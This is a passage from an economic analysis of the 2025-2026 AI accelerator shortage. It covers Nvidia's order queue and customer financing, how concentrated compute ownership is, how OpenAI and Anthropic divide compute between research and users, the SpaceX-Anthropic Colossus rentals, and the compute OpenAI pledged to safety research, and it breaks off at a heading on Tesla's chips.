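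The risk of getting too many chips discourages firms from inflating their orders. In the 1997 model, firms place their orders before they know how much the supplier will produce. Suppose customers can't cancel, and there is a 10% chance that the supplier can fill every order. If A orders 160 while B orders 80, A gains about 17 chips in a shortage but ends up with 80 it doesn't need if supply is ample. On average it gains 0.9 × 16.7 = 15 useful chips and 0.1 × 80 = 8 useless ones. Doubling the order is therefore profitable if A's gain from a useful chip is more than about half its loss on a useless one. If A can cancel for free, it loses nothing on the surplus, so doubling is always profitable.

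A supplier that treats every order as real demand will build too much. Once it can make 160 chips, both firms can get all they need, so they cancel their extra orders and total orders fall by half, even though the firms' needs haven't changed. Much the same happened to chip makers after the pandemic.

Nvidia's queue, as Huang describes it, removes the advantage of a larger share, but companies still gain by ordering early and ordering too much. Suppose Nvidia can deliver 100 chips a quarter and company A orders just before company B. If each orders 80, A gets all of its chips in the first quarter, while B gets 20 then and 60 in the second. If A orders 160 instead, to be on the safe side, it gets all 100 chips in the first quarter and 60 in the second. B then gets 40 chips in the second quarter and the other 40 in the third.

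Nvidia can limit the damage by checking data centres. If A has power for only 80 chips, Nvidia can send the remaining 20 from the first quarter to B. This gives A a reason to exaggerate its construction progress, so somebody has to inspect the site, as TSMC's team in the United States now does.

Lee and his co-authors suggested that suppliers allocate scarce goods according to past sales, which customers can't inflate, and that they make orders harder to cancel. Allocation by past sales protects established customers and makes it difficult for a new AI company to get any chips. Prepayment is open to newcomers who have the money, and it makes exaggerated orders expensive. Nvidia has paid some of its suppliers in advance, so they can believe its forecasts more readily too.

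### Nvidia's money in its customers' hands

Nvidia increasingly helps customers find the money to order its chips. Patel cited reports that it had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and promised up to $6.3 billion in further support. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out accelerators. When Patel suggested that Nvidia gives neoclouds extra chips to keep them in business, Huang rejected the idea, but he also said that CoreWeave wouldn't exist without Nvidia's help. Nvidia may treat every order in the queue alike and still influence, through its investments, who can afford to place one.

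Nvidia's largest commitments are to OpenAI. In September 2025 it pledged to invest up to $100 billion in the company, but Fortune (2025) reported that in December the two still had only a letter of intent. By April 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was speaking of an investment of about $30 billion. In July, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, and Nvidia's shares fell by 4.5% that morning. The guarantee it gave in August covers up to $105 billion, according to Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*.

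SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build and own the Ohio data center and lease it to OpenAI for ten years, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* adds that Nvidia's guarantee takes effect only as SB Energy completes buildings and the leases begin. The site is planned for eight gigawatts of computing equipment, and the first 800 megawatts should open in 2028.

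Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia's support helps a customer pay for Nvidia's own products. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) describes a worry that demand for chips is partly artificial. If OpenAI got into trouble, Nvidia could lose a large customer and have to honour its guarantee at the same time. Martin complains instead that Nvidia worsens the shortage by using its wealth to turn AI developers' wishes into firm orders.

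Artificial demand is less worrying than usual during a shortage. If OpenAI had cancelled an order in 2026, Nvidia could have sold the chips to the next company in the queue. The risk is greater from 2028, when many of the new fabs and substrate lines will be running and Nvidia will have to find buyers for everything it has promised to purchase.

Huang defends the investments by arguing that developers such as OpenAI need more money than venture capital firms can provide, and says that Nvidia tries to support all the leading ones so as not to pick winners. But a developer too small to attract an investment still has to compete for chips with companies that Nvidia has helped. Nvidia also has a commercial motive. Huang told Patel that he regretted not investing in Anthropic early on. Anthropic raised its money elsewhere, and Patel noted that it now runs mostly on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

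### What competition law can reach

Even a dominant supplier is usually free to choose its customers. A competition case would need evidence that Nvidia used the shortage to exclude its rivals, for instance by delaying deliveries to customers who also bought from AMD, or by reserving packaging capacity it didn't need. Economists call the second tactic foreclosure, which Akimitsu defines as using control of a bottleneck to deny competitors an input they need. The size of Nvidia's packaging reservation doesn't prove foreclosure, because Nvidia has customers waiting for the chips.

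Nvidia told investors in early 2024 that authorities in the European Union and China, among others, had requested information on its GPU sales and how it allocated supply. Such requests are preliminary and are not accusations. Akimitsu finds that competition authorities have concentrated on AI models rather than on chip allocation. A British review in 2023 treated computing power mainly as an obstacle for new model developers. The US Federal Trade Commission went a little further in 2025, when it studied partnerships between cloud companies and developers, including their effect on access to computing power.

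Akimitsu argues that competition law can't reach the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, because they are abroad or in the hands of states. This argument is more convincing for TSMC than for Nvidia. American authorities would find it hard to make a Taiwanese company build or share capacity, but they can examine how Nvidia, an American company, reserves capacity, treats customers and invests.

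### How concentrated is the ownership of AI compute?

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, which is the square of TSMC's share of about 90%. HBM scores 4,174. The cloud market scores 1,410, about what a market split equally among seven companies would score.

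The cloud figure probably understates how concentrated the ownership of accelerators is, because it covers cloud services in general and misses the chips that companies such as Meta buy for their own use. Nvidia's sales are a better guide. In April 2026, Patel put the five largest hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue at 60%. If Nvidia supplies 86% of all accelerators, those five companies receive at least 52% of the new ones (0.60 × 0.86). Google and Amazon also own many of the accelerators that Nvidia doesn't make. If the five had all of those, their share would be 66%.

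This range of 52% to 66% is rough because it is based on shares of revenue, not chips, and leaves out the accelerators that companies already own. But it fits the pattern of investment. CNAS reports that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

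Companies that own accelerators often rent them to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A cloud company must therefore divide its accelerators between its own models and the developers who rent from it.

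## What does the shortage do to AI development and use?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers and also its competitors. In its October 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Developers must also divide the compute they obtain among training new models, running the experiments behind them and answering users.

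### How a developer divides its compute

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's compute spending than about any other AI company's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. OpenAI recorded $1 billion in research costs for the year but was spreading the cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure.

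Very little of the research money paid for the training runs that produced finished models. Epoch AI puts those runs at about $500 million, or 10% of the research total. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With values from the middle of those ranges, the cost is

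70,000 chips × 125 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $420 million.

A developer that runs short of chips can save a lot of compute by running fewer experiments, while still protecting its next big training run. Customers wouldn't notice for some time, because the loss is that some ideas go untested.

The split of compute between research and users varies by company and year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI in 2025, and Epoch AI also worked out Anthropic's spending for that year from press reports. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) covers the first half of 2026, using Anthropic's prospectus.

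| Developer | Period | Research and development | Serving users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | Downing |

At OpenAI, users took a larger share in 2025 than in 2024, and the company's accounts are consistent with this. According to TechSpot, its cost of revenue, which is probably largely inference, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion, while research and development spending, including salaries, rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. At Anthropic, the users' share seems to have fallen from about 40% in 2025 to less than a third in 2026, although the 2025 figures come from projections and the 2026 figures from the company's own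 filing.

In a video from late 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complained that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to launch new features and invest in research, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports. In an interview that the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart summarised in *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, he said OpenAI had only two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent that can solve difficult problems at work, but didn't have enough compute for both. It had already moved compute from Sora, its video generator, to another branch of its models.

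Moving compute away from Sora may have been sensible even without a shortage, if few people wanted to pay for AI video. Brockman's account is good evidence that teams at OpenAI compete for compute, but weaker evidence that more chips would have saved any particular project.

### Limits on customers

CNAS lists five ways for a developer to cope with too little compute: tighter usage limits, higher prices, less research, smaller models and a lower-quality product. It reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had introduced stricter limits on its Claude models at peak hours. The consultancy Forrester found that new limits had frustrated many of Anthropic's customers. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, it also expects AI companies to stop subsidising their customers' use, which would raise prices whether or not chips remain scarce.

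Anthropic tightened its usage limits in a half-year when less than a third of its compute bill went to serving customers. If customers got 30% of the compute and research got 70%, moving a tenth of the research compute to customers would have let Anthropic handle about 23% more usage (7 ÷ 30). The limits therefore reflected a decision to protect research as well as a shortage of chips. Shifting compute is harder in practice, because customers tend to arrive at the same hours, and the thousands of linked chips in a training run are tied up for weeks and can't be freed for a few hours each day.

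Anthropic kept growing despite the limits. According to CNAS, its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. Chiam and colleagues write that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February and would have added more with more compute. This is plausible, but hard to check. Some customers who hit a limit come back later, and others go to a competitor, so the industry may lose fewer sales than Anthropic does.

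Anthropic's compute costs have also risen relative to its revenue. They were $5.6 billion, or 48% of revenue, in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter they reached 58% of revenue, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Scarcity may have contributed by raising the price of compute, but costs would also rise if Anthropic did more research or rented capacity before it had customers to fill it.

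### Old chips that cost more to rent

The rent on old accelerators is a better measure of the shortage, because it should normally fall. If a new chip does three times as much work as an H100 and rents for $6 an hour, an hour on the H100 should be worth about $2. As newer chips get cheaper to rent, the H100 should too. Its rent can rise only if customers can't get enough of the new chips or if the new chips also become more expensive.

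CNAS found that an H100, which it dates to 2023, cost more to rent in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier. In March, Chiam and colleagues reported that on-demand prices were still rising for the whole Hopper generation, which was almost two generations old. These findings are not independent, because CNAS got some of its price data from SemiAnalysis, where Chiam and colleagues work.

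On-demand prices may exaggerate the rise because they apply only to the capacity left after large customers have signed long contracts. When little is left, a few customers with urgent needs can push up the price while most of the industry still pays rates agreed a year earlier. An hour on an H100 may also be worth more because the chip can now run a much more useful model. Rents could therefore rise even if the supply of chips grew quickly, as long as demand grew faster.

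Companies also keep old equipment for longer. CNAS reports that Meta extended the planned life of some older data centres because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough. Meta's decision is stronger evidence of a shortage than a general complaint about supply, since old servers usually cost more to run for the same amount of work.

Executives have made many such general complaints. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called the company "supply constrained" even as it added capacity. In November 2025, an OpenAI spokesman said that demand for AI exceeded the available supply of compute. Fortune (2025) quotes the remark in an article on OpenAI's losses. The company had by then committed to $1.4 trillion of computing deals over eight years and had to justify them to investors. In 2026, Brockman told an audience that there would never be enough compute to meet all the demand, according to Big Technology's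 *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. Gizmodo suspected that his earlier video was partly meant to justify data centres that OpenAI's revenue could not pay for.

Talk of scarcity helps suppliers by supporting high prices and encouraging customers to order early. A cloud company with disappointing growth can also blame its chip suppliers and claim that customers are waiting.

When a company tells customers it can't serve them, the statement is more credible because the company may lose them to a competitor. The spending figures in Anthropic's prospectus deserve more trust than remarks at a conference, because Anthropic can be sued if the figures are false. The prospectus's warnings about future shortages are less informative, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from later claims.

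### Who loses first

Large developers can pay more or sign contracts years in advance. Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure. Fortune reported that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity, in case its future products and research needed more than it had planned. This reserve is sensible for OpenAI, but if it sits unused, other companies have less capacity to rent.

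Small firms depend on the computing capacity that larger customers leave. Chiam and colleagues asked every neocloud they knew for a small cluster in March 2026 and found that other customers had already taken everything. A start-up that needs 100 accelerators for a month has trouble getting them, even though that is a small share of total demand, because a cloud company would rather keep a large customer for three years. The start-up can still pay a developer for access to a finished model, but it is then subject to that developer's usage limits and can't train a model of its own.

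University researchers have even less money. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme, gives scientists access to computing power and other resources. Congress approved $30 million to continue it through the 2026 fiscal year, while analysts expected the hyperscalers to invest around $690 billion in AI. CNAS calculates that companies were investing roughly $23,000 for each dollar that went to NAIRR.

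This ratio exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it leaves out other public spending on computers for science, and because the companies' money pays for buildings and equipment that will last for years. But the gap is almost as large when measured in chips. Epoch AI treats $2 per H100-hour as the typical market price when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. At that price, $30 million pays for 15 million hours, or about 1,700 H100s running all year. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, about a thousand times as many. If the price rises to $3 per hour, the same grant pays for only about 1,100 chips.

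CNAS wants Congress to increase NAIRR's budget significantly. During a shortage, extra money mostly moves compute from one user to another rather than adding to the supply. But NAIRR is so small that doubling it would take only about 1,700 H100s from other users, which is probably fewer than OpenAI added on an average day in 2025.

The shortage also affects consumers, because their devices need some of the same types of memory and advanced logic as AI accelerators. Prices for NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and laptops, rose by over 300% in 2025, partly because AI servers need it too. CNAS cites analysts who expected the shortage and higher prices to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. In March, according to Chiam and colleagues, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had still based their orders on the assumption that smartphone sales would grow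 slightly.

Chiam and colleagues found that TSMC was giving AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics for its 3-nanometre wafers. AI chips are larger and sell for more, and AI has brought TSMC most of its growth. A phone company that can't get enough wafers may have to keep an old model on sale for longer or move early to the 2-nanometre generation. Consumers then pay more for a phone or keep their old one, so many people each lose a little, even if they never use AI.

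### The compute that OpenAI promised to safety research

Safety researchers need chips too, and they compete for them with colleagues whose work leads more directly to products. To find out whether a model will deceive its users, for example, safety researchers have to run the model many times and may have to train altered versions of it.

In 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work over four years. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the team had never received this compute, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team got far less through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. One of these people said there had never been any clear metrics.

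The pledge's wording leaves its size unclear. It covers a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement, not compute it would acquire later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. If the pledge referred to roughly that stock, the team's share was about 20,600 H100s. That would have been only 1.2% of the 1.74 million that OpenAI was using by the end of 2025. Many people understood the promise as a fifth of everything OpenAI had, which would have been almost 350,000 H100s by then. The pledge would also have been larger than 20,600 if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

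The sources who spoke to Fortune were close to the team and presumably wanted it to have more compute. Still, they complained that the team received far less than OpenAI had promised, so disputing what the 20% was a share of wouldn't fully answer their complaint. A safety team is at a disadvantage when managers revise the budget every quarter, because a new product can bring in revenue within weeks, while safety research may take years to show benefits, some of which may go to other companies.

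Since then, no frontier developer appears to have regularly published the share of its compute that goes to safety research. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending has categories for research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but none for safety. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety research loses more compute than other research when chips are short.

Such a figure would need a careful definition. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which makes them safer and also easier to sell. A company that counted all of this training could report a high safety share without doing any more research on the problems that the Superalignment team was created to solve. Companies could avoid this by separately reporting compute for teams that have no product to deliver.

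### Does the shortage slow AI progress?

Even if chip production determines how fast compute grows, as CNAS argued, AI progress also depends on how well developers use their compute, so it can be faster or slower than compute growth.

The shortage has made compute grow more slowly than developers would like, but compute has still grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. The estimate is fairly solid because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computers use.

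The delay from slower growth is easy to calculate. If compute multiplies by *g* every year, the time it takes to reach *k* times as much is

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year needs 1.7 years to get ten times as much. Total capacity has lately grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 2.4 years. A developer that slowed from the first rate to the second would therefore reach its next tenfold increase about nine months late. The chip shortage would explain only part of that delay, since developers can also run short of electricity or money.

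Frontier developers can delay the slowdown by taking compute from others, so they would feel the full effect of a shortage last. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 45%, the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year, and they quadrupled their own compute each year, they would need 69% of the total after one year and 107% after two. They could therefore keep growing at their old rate for more than a year, but only by displacing smaller developers and other uses, such as the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media.

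Greater efficiency also helps. In the year that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work. CNAS argues that demand for compute has grown faster than efficiency. This explains well why the shortage persists, but it doesn't mean progress has stalled. If agents become cheaper and people use them more, AI can do far more work even while chips remain scarce.

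OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier model, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not yet know how to use much more compute productively in post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model's reasoning and behaviour. Market pressure also discouraged it from spending more time and compute on the model. So a developer can make progress with a smaller final training run. But OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, and GPT-5 probably needed more compute than GPT-4.5 once its experiments are counted.

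Because so much compute goes into experiments, a shortage probably slows the leading developers more than those who follow them. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns which ideas worked could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. A follower can skip most failed experiments. A leader with too few chips has to guess which experiments matter most and may not find out for years that it guessed wrong.

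The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, predicts that scaling up AI training will remain feasible until 2030. Even if a severe shortage in 2026 forces developers to wait for chips, pay more for them and give up other projects, they may still be able to train much larger models by the end of the decade.

Measuring the shortage's effect would require knowing what developers would have done with the chips they couldn't get. If they would have used them mostly to serve more customers, the shortage hurt their revenue more than their research. If they would have used them for experiments, the loss to research depends on whether those experiments would have produced useful results, which researchers can't know in advance.

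The shortage may affect which company leads more than how fast the whole field moves. Brockman has suggested that if the leading developers' models keep improving at a similar pace, the developer with the most compute will win. His company is spending heavily on this theory, but if he is even partly right, developers have good reason to seek chips that already belong to someone else.

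## How does computing power pass from one company to another?

A company that wants another's computing power can take over its place in the delivery queue, buy its chips, rent them, or buy the whole company. Transfers can also begin inside a single firm, when a cloud company shifts accelerators between its own teams and its customers, or when a chip designer uses its factory reservations for a different product.

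| Channel | Who decides | Who must consent | Who waits | Record, and who sees it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping delivery slots | The customer giving up the slot | The designer and the other customer | The customer giving up the slot | Emails and changed delivery dates, usually private | Tesla to X, reported in 2024 |
| Reselling chips | The owner | The buyer, and sometimes an export authority | The seller, if it needs replacements | Invoices, usually private | Server makers selling on Nvidia chips in 2026 |
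| Renting out a cluster | The owner | The tenant | The owner's own teams | A contract, which may appear in part in securities filings | SpaceX to Anthropic, 2026 |
| Moving capacity within a cloud company | Its managers | Nobody, except customers with reserved capacity | The team or customer that loses out | Internal schedules, almost always private | SpaceX putting Grok Imagine behind paying tenants, 2026 |
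| Moving a designer's capacity between products | The designer | The foundry | Buyers of the dropped product | Revised factory orders, private unless someone talks to the press | Nvidia's H200 to Vera Rubin, 2026 |
| Acquiring the owner | The boards of both companies | Usually the target's shareholders, sometimes regulators | Anyone the new owner puts second | A merger agreement, often public | SpaceX buying xAI, 2026 |

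Server makers and distributors routinely resell chips. Other companies can also sell their spare chips without telling the public, unless the sale is large enough to matter to investors. Companies that want to swap delivery slots need the chip designer to agree. A designer has more freedom when it shifts manufacturing capacity between its own products. When Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin in March 2026, as CNAS describes, it needed TSMC's cooperation but not that of customers who still wanted H200s.

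An acquisition transfers all of a company's chips at once, without any having to be moved. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired his AI developer xAI and its data centres in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX then rented many of the chips to xAI's competitors.

### Rentals between rival developers

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, trains a model called Grok on a group of data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, named Colossus. On 6 May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok, use the whole of the oldest site, Colossus 1. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) puts the site at over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, a mixture of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s.

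Anthropic badly needed the chips it rented from SpaceX, which were already running, because new ones would have taken many months to arrive. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced the rental together with looser limits for customers. That day, the company doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for most paid plans and stopped lowering them at peak hours for individual subscribers.

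A month later SpaceX made a similar agreement with Google, which trains the Gemini models. Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google could cancel the agreement if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September. In July, Anthropic and Meta were reportedly discussing a $10 billion data-centre lease, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026).

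By June, Anthropic's rental had grown to about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, while Google's covered about 110,000, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports. With 730 hours in a month, the two prices are

Anthropic: $1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

Google: $920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.46 per GPU-hour.

Google probably gets newer chips, since Anthropic's share includes the old H100s and H200s at Colossus 1. The fees also pay for electricity, buildings and other equipment, so neither figure is the price of renting a chip alone. Both are well above Epoch AI's earlier figure of $2 an hour for an H100.

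### Why SpaceX gave up the chips

SpaceX had planned to train its best models on three linked Colossus sites. But Colossus 1 is more than ten miles from the other two, and data took too long to travel between them over an ageing network, according to people familiar with the work. 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the mix of chips made this worse. Colossus 1 contains several generations of chips, while the newer sites use mostly Blackwell chips, and in a training run spread over many machines, the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones before each new step. SpaceX reportedly concluded that it would earn more by renting out Colossus 1 than by fixing the problem.

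Anthropic could still make good use of the site, because chips running a model for users don't have to synchronize with chips ten miles away. Anthropic said the new capacity would go to its subscribers. The chips were therefore worth more to Anthropic than to their owner, even though both companies train large models.

This explanation doesn't cover the whole rental. The agreements also gave Anthropic capacity at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, according to a passage from SpaceX's share prospectus that Willison (2026) reproduced. That site must have been useful to SpaceX, so in renting out chips there, it chose rent over letting its own researchers use them for Grok.

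The rental has since grown much larger. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told investors. In June, SpaceX described payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. In October, Anthropic put its commitment at up to $120.5 billion. It expected SpaceX to finish delivering the capacity in December, after which payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month.

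Under the October terms, either company can cancel the agreements early with 90 days' notice, but only after January or March 2027, depending on the agreement. Musk said in May that the short term was SpaceX's idea, and that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became extremely tight.

This kind of exit right is worth more to the owner while rents are rising, because the owner can cancel and either charge the next tenant more or use the chips itself. If rents fall, the tenant can threaten to leave and ask for a lower price. During a shortage, 90 days is a short time for a tenant to find hundreds of thousands of replacement chips. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) describes Musk's response in November to reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027. He said SpaceX would happily take the capacity back, but that the opposite might well happen. Both companies have reason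 to sound relaxed, because they may soon have to negotiate with each other.

### How much outsiders can learn about a rental

The Colossus rentals are unusually well documented because SpaceX and Anthropic both prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. American law requires companies that do this to describe their important business, though they don't always have to publish the contracts.

On 29 May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreements. SpaceX argued for keeping them private, saying that they were ordinary business and that it did not substantially depend on them. It added that either side could cancel and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers given the shortage".

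That argument was more convincing in June than in October. One client, which SpaceX calls "Customer B", provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg has reported that Customer B is Anthropic. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts AI revenue for the quarter at $7.6 billion, so Customer B probably accounted for about two-thirds of it. SpaceX could perhaps rent the chips to another client, but replacing $5 billion a quarter would take time even in a shortage.

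In the second quarter, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, for $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and it filed a formal notice of the merger agreement. The rental to Anthropic could be worth twice as much, but the public learned of its longer terms from Anthropic's prospectus. If SpaceX had rented to a private company with no plans to sell shares, those terms might have stayed secret.

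Outside researchers can identify some of the companies that own and use AI chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the site's chips and names Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI and Reflection, another AI developer, as users. It puts the site's computing power at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. The list doesn't show how many chips each user has or whose work SpaceX would interrupt first.

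### Cloud companies that compete with their customers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also choose, on a larger scale, between using computing power for their own models and renting it to customers. According to a draft of Anthropic's prospectus cited by Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*, Anthropic has committed $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, a total of $252 billion.

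A cloud company earns revenue immediately when it rents out an hour on an accelerator. If its own researchers use the hour, it may earn more, but perhaps years later or not at all. Its managers can shift accelerator time between customers and researchers without asking anyone. They must honour the contracts of customers who have reserved capacity, but customers who pay by the hour don't have that protection.

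Google has promised Anthropic a great deal of computing power while renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. It could have kept more computing power for itself by selling less to Anthropic, but it may prefer to keep a large customer and rent the difference. Or its cloud customers may want Nvidia GPUs in particular, while much of what Google supplies to Anthropic runs on TPUs. Either way, a cloud company that can rent from others doesn't have to take a chip from its researchers for each one it promises to a customer.

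SpaceX has been more open than most companies about the tension between renting out computing power and using it for its own AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Musk warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI, and told engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs. By November, rent from Anthropic and Google made up more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and Musk had pushed aside internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which generates images and video. The rental income doesn't show whether this was the right decision. Grok Imagine may have been too weak a product to justify its chips, and SpaceX will know only later whether Grok fell behind for lack of them.

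When a company moves chips from its own researchers to its customers, its shareholders still own the chips and receive the rent. They may dislike the decision, but nobody has taken anything from them. Companies that rent chips have more reason to worry, as Anthropic warned its investors.

### When a transfer helps everyone

Let *v* be the value that the first company would have got from the chips while it goes without them, *w* the value that the second company gets from them, and *p* the price that the second pays. Then

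first company's gain = *p* − *v*

second company's gain = *w* − *p*

total gain = *w* − *v*.

Both companies benefit if the price lies between *v* and *w*. Suppose the first company's data centre will have no electricity for six months, so its chips would sit idle and *v* is about zero. If the second company could earn 80 from them in that time, any price between 0 and 80 leaves both better off. Colossus 1 was a milder case, since SpaceX could run the chips but had trouble using them as it had planned.

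During a shortage, the first company's owners lose money when it gives away idle chips, even though the company loses no work, because other companies would pay for those chips or for the delivery slot. If somebody else had offered 50, the owners lose 50. *v* should therefore include the best offer the company turned down, along with the company's own use of the chips.

Unrelated companies rarely agree to a transfer that makes one of them worse off, except by mistake. The risk of such a transfer is greater when one person controls both companies. Suppose that a controller owns 20% of the first company and 80% of the second, and moves chips from the first to the second without payment. The chips were worth 100 to the first company but only 80 to the second.

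| | Change in value |
|---|---|
| Controller, as owner of 20% of the first company | −20 |
| Controller, as owner of 80% of the second company | +64 |
| Other owners of the first company | −80 |
| Other owners of the second company | +16 |
| Everyone together | −20 |

The controller gains 44 from a decision that destroys 20 in value, and the other owners of the first company bear the loss. A fair price removes this incentive. If the second company had to pay 100 for the chips, it would lose 20 on the deal and the controller would lose 16, so the chips would stay with the first company.

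Judging a transfer requires knowing what use of the chips the first company gave up, what it received in return, and who approved the deal. The lost use depends on how many chips there were and when the company could have switched them on. A company whose building is late could be fairly compensated with an earlier place in a later queue instead of money, provided that the second company really gives up that place. Approval counts most if it comes from directors or shareholders who own nothing in the receiving company, since they have no reason to accept a bad bargain.

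By this test, the Anthropic rental looks like ordinary business. SpaceX gave up little at Colossus 1 and rather more at Colossus II, and it receives billions of dollars a month in return. Musk had no obvious motive to undercharge, since he runs SpaceX but not Anthropic and has publicly criticised Claude, as International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes. A SpaceX shareholder could still argue that Grok needed the chips more than SpaceX needed the rent, but that is a disagreement about strategy. By contrast, when one person runs both companies, the evidence of what each gave up and received may exist only in internal emails, which outsiders may not see until a dispute reaches court.

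## What happened to the Nvidia chips reserved for Tesla?

Tesla uses data from its cars to train its driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving, and does much of this training on Nvidia accelerators. In 2023 Musk told shareholders that Tesla would take Nvidia's hardware as fast as Nvidia could deliver it, according to a letter by the US senator Elizabeth Warren (2024). By the end of 2023 he was sending 12,000 of the chips reserved for Tesla to X.

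### The swap of December 2023

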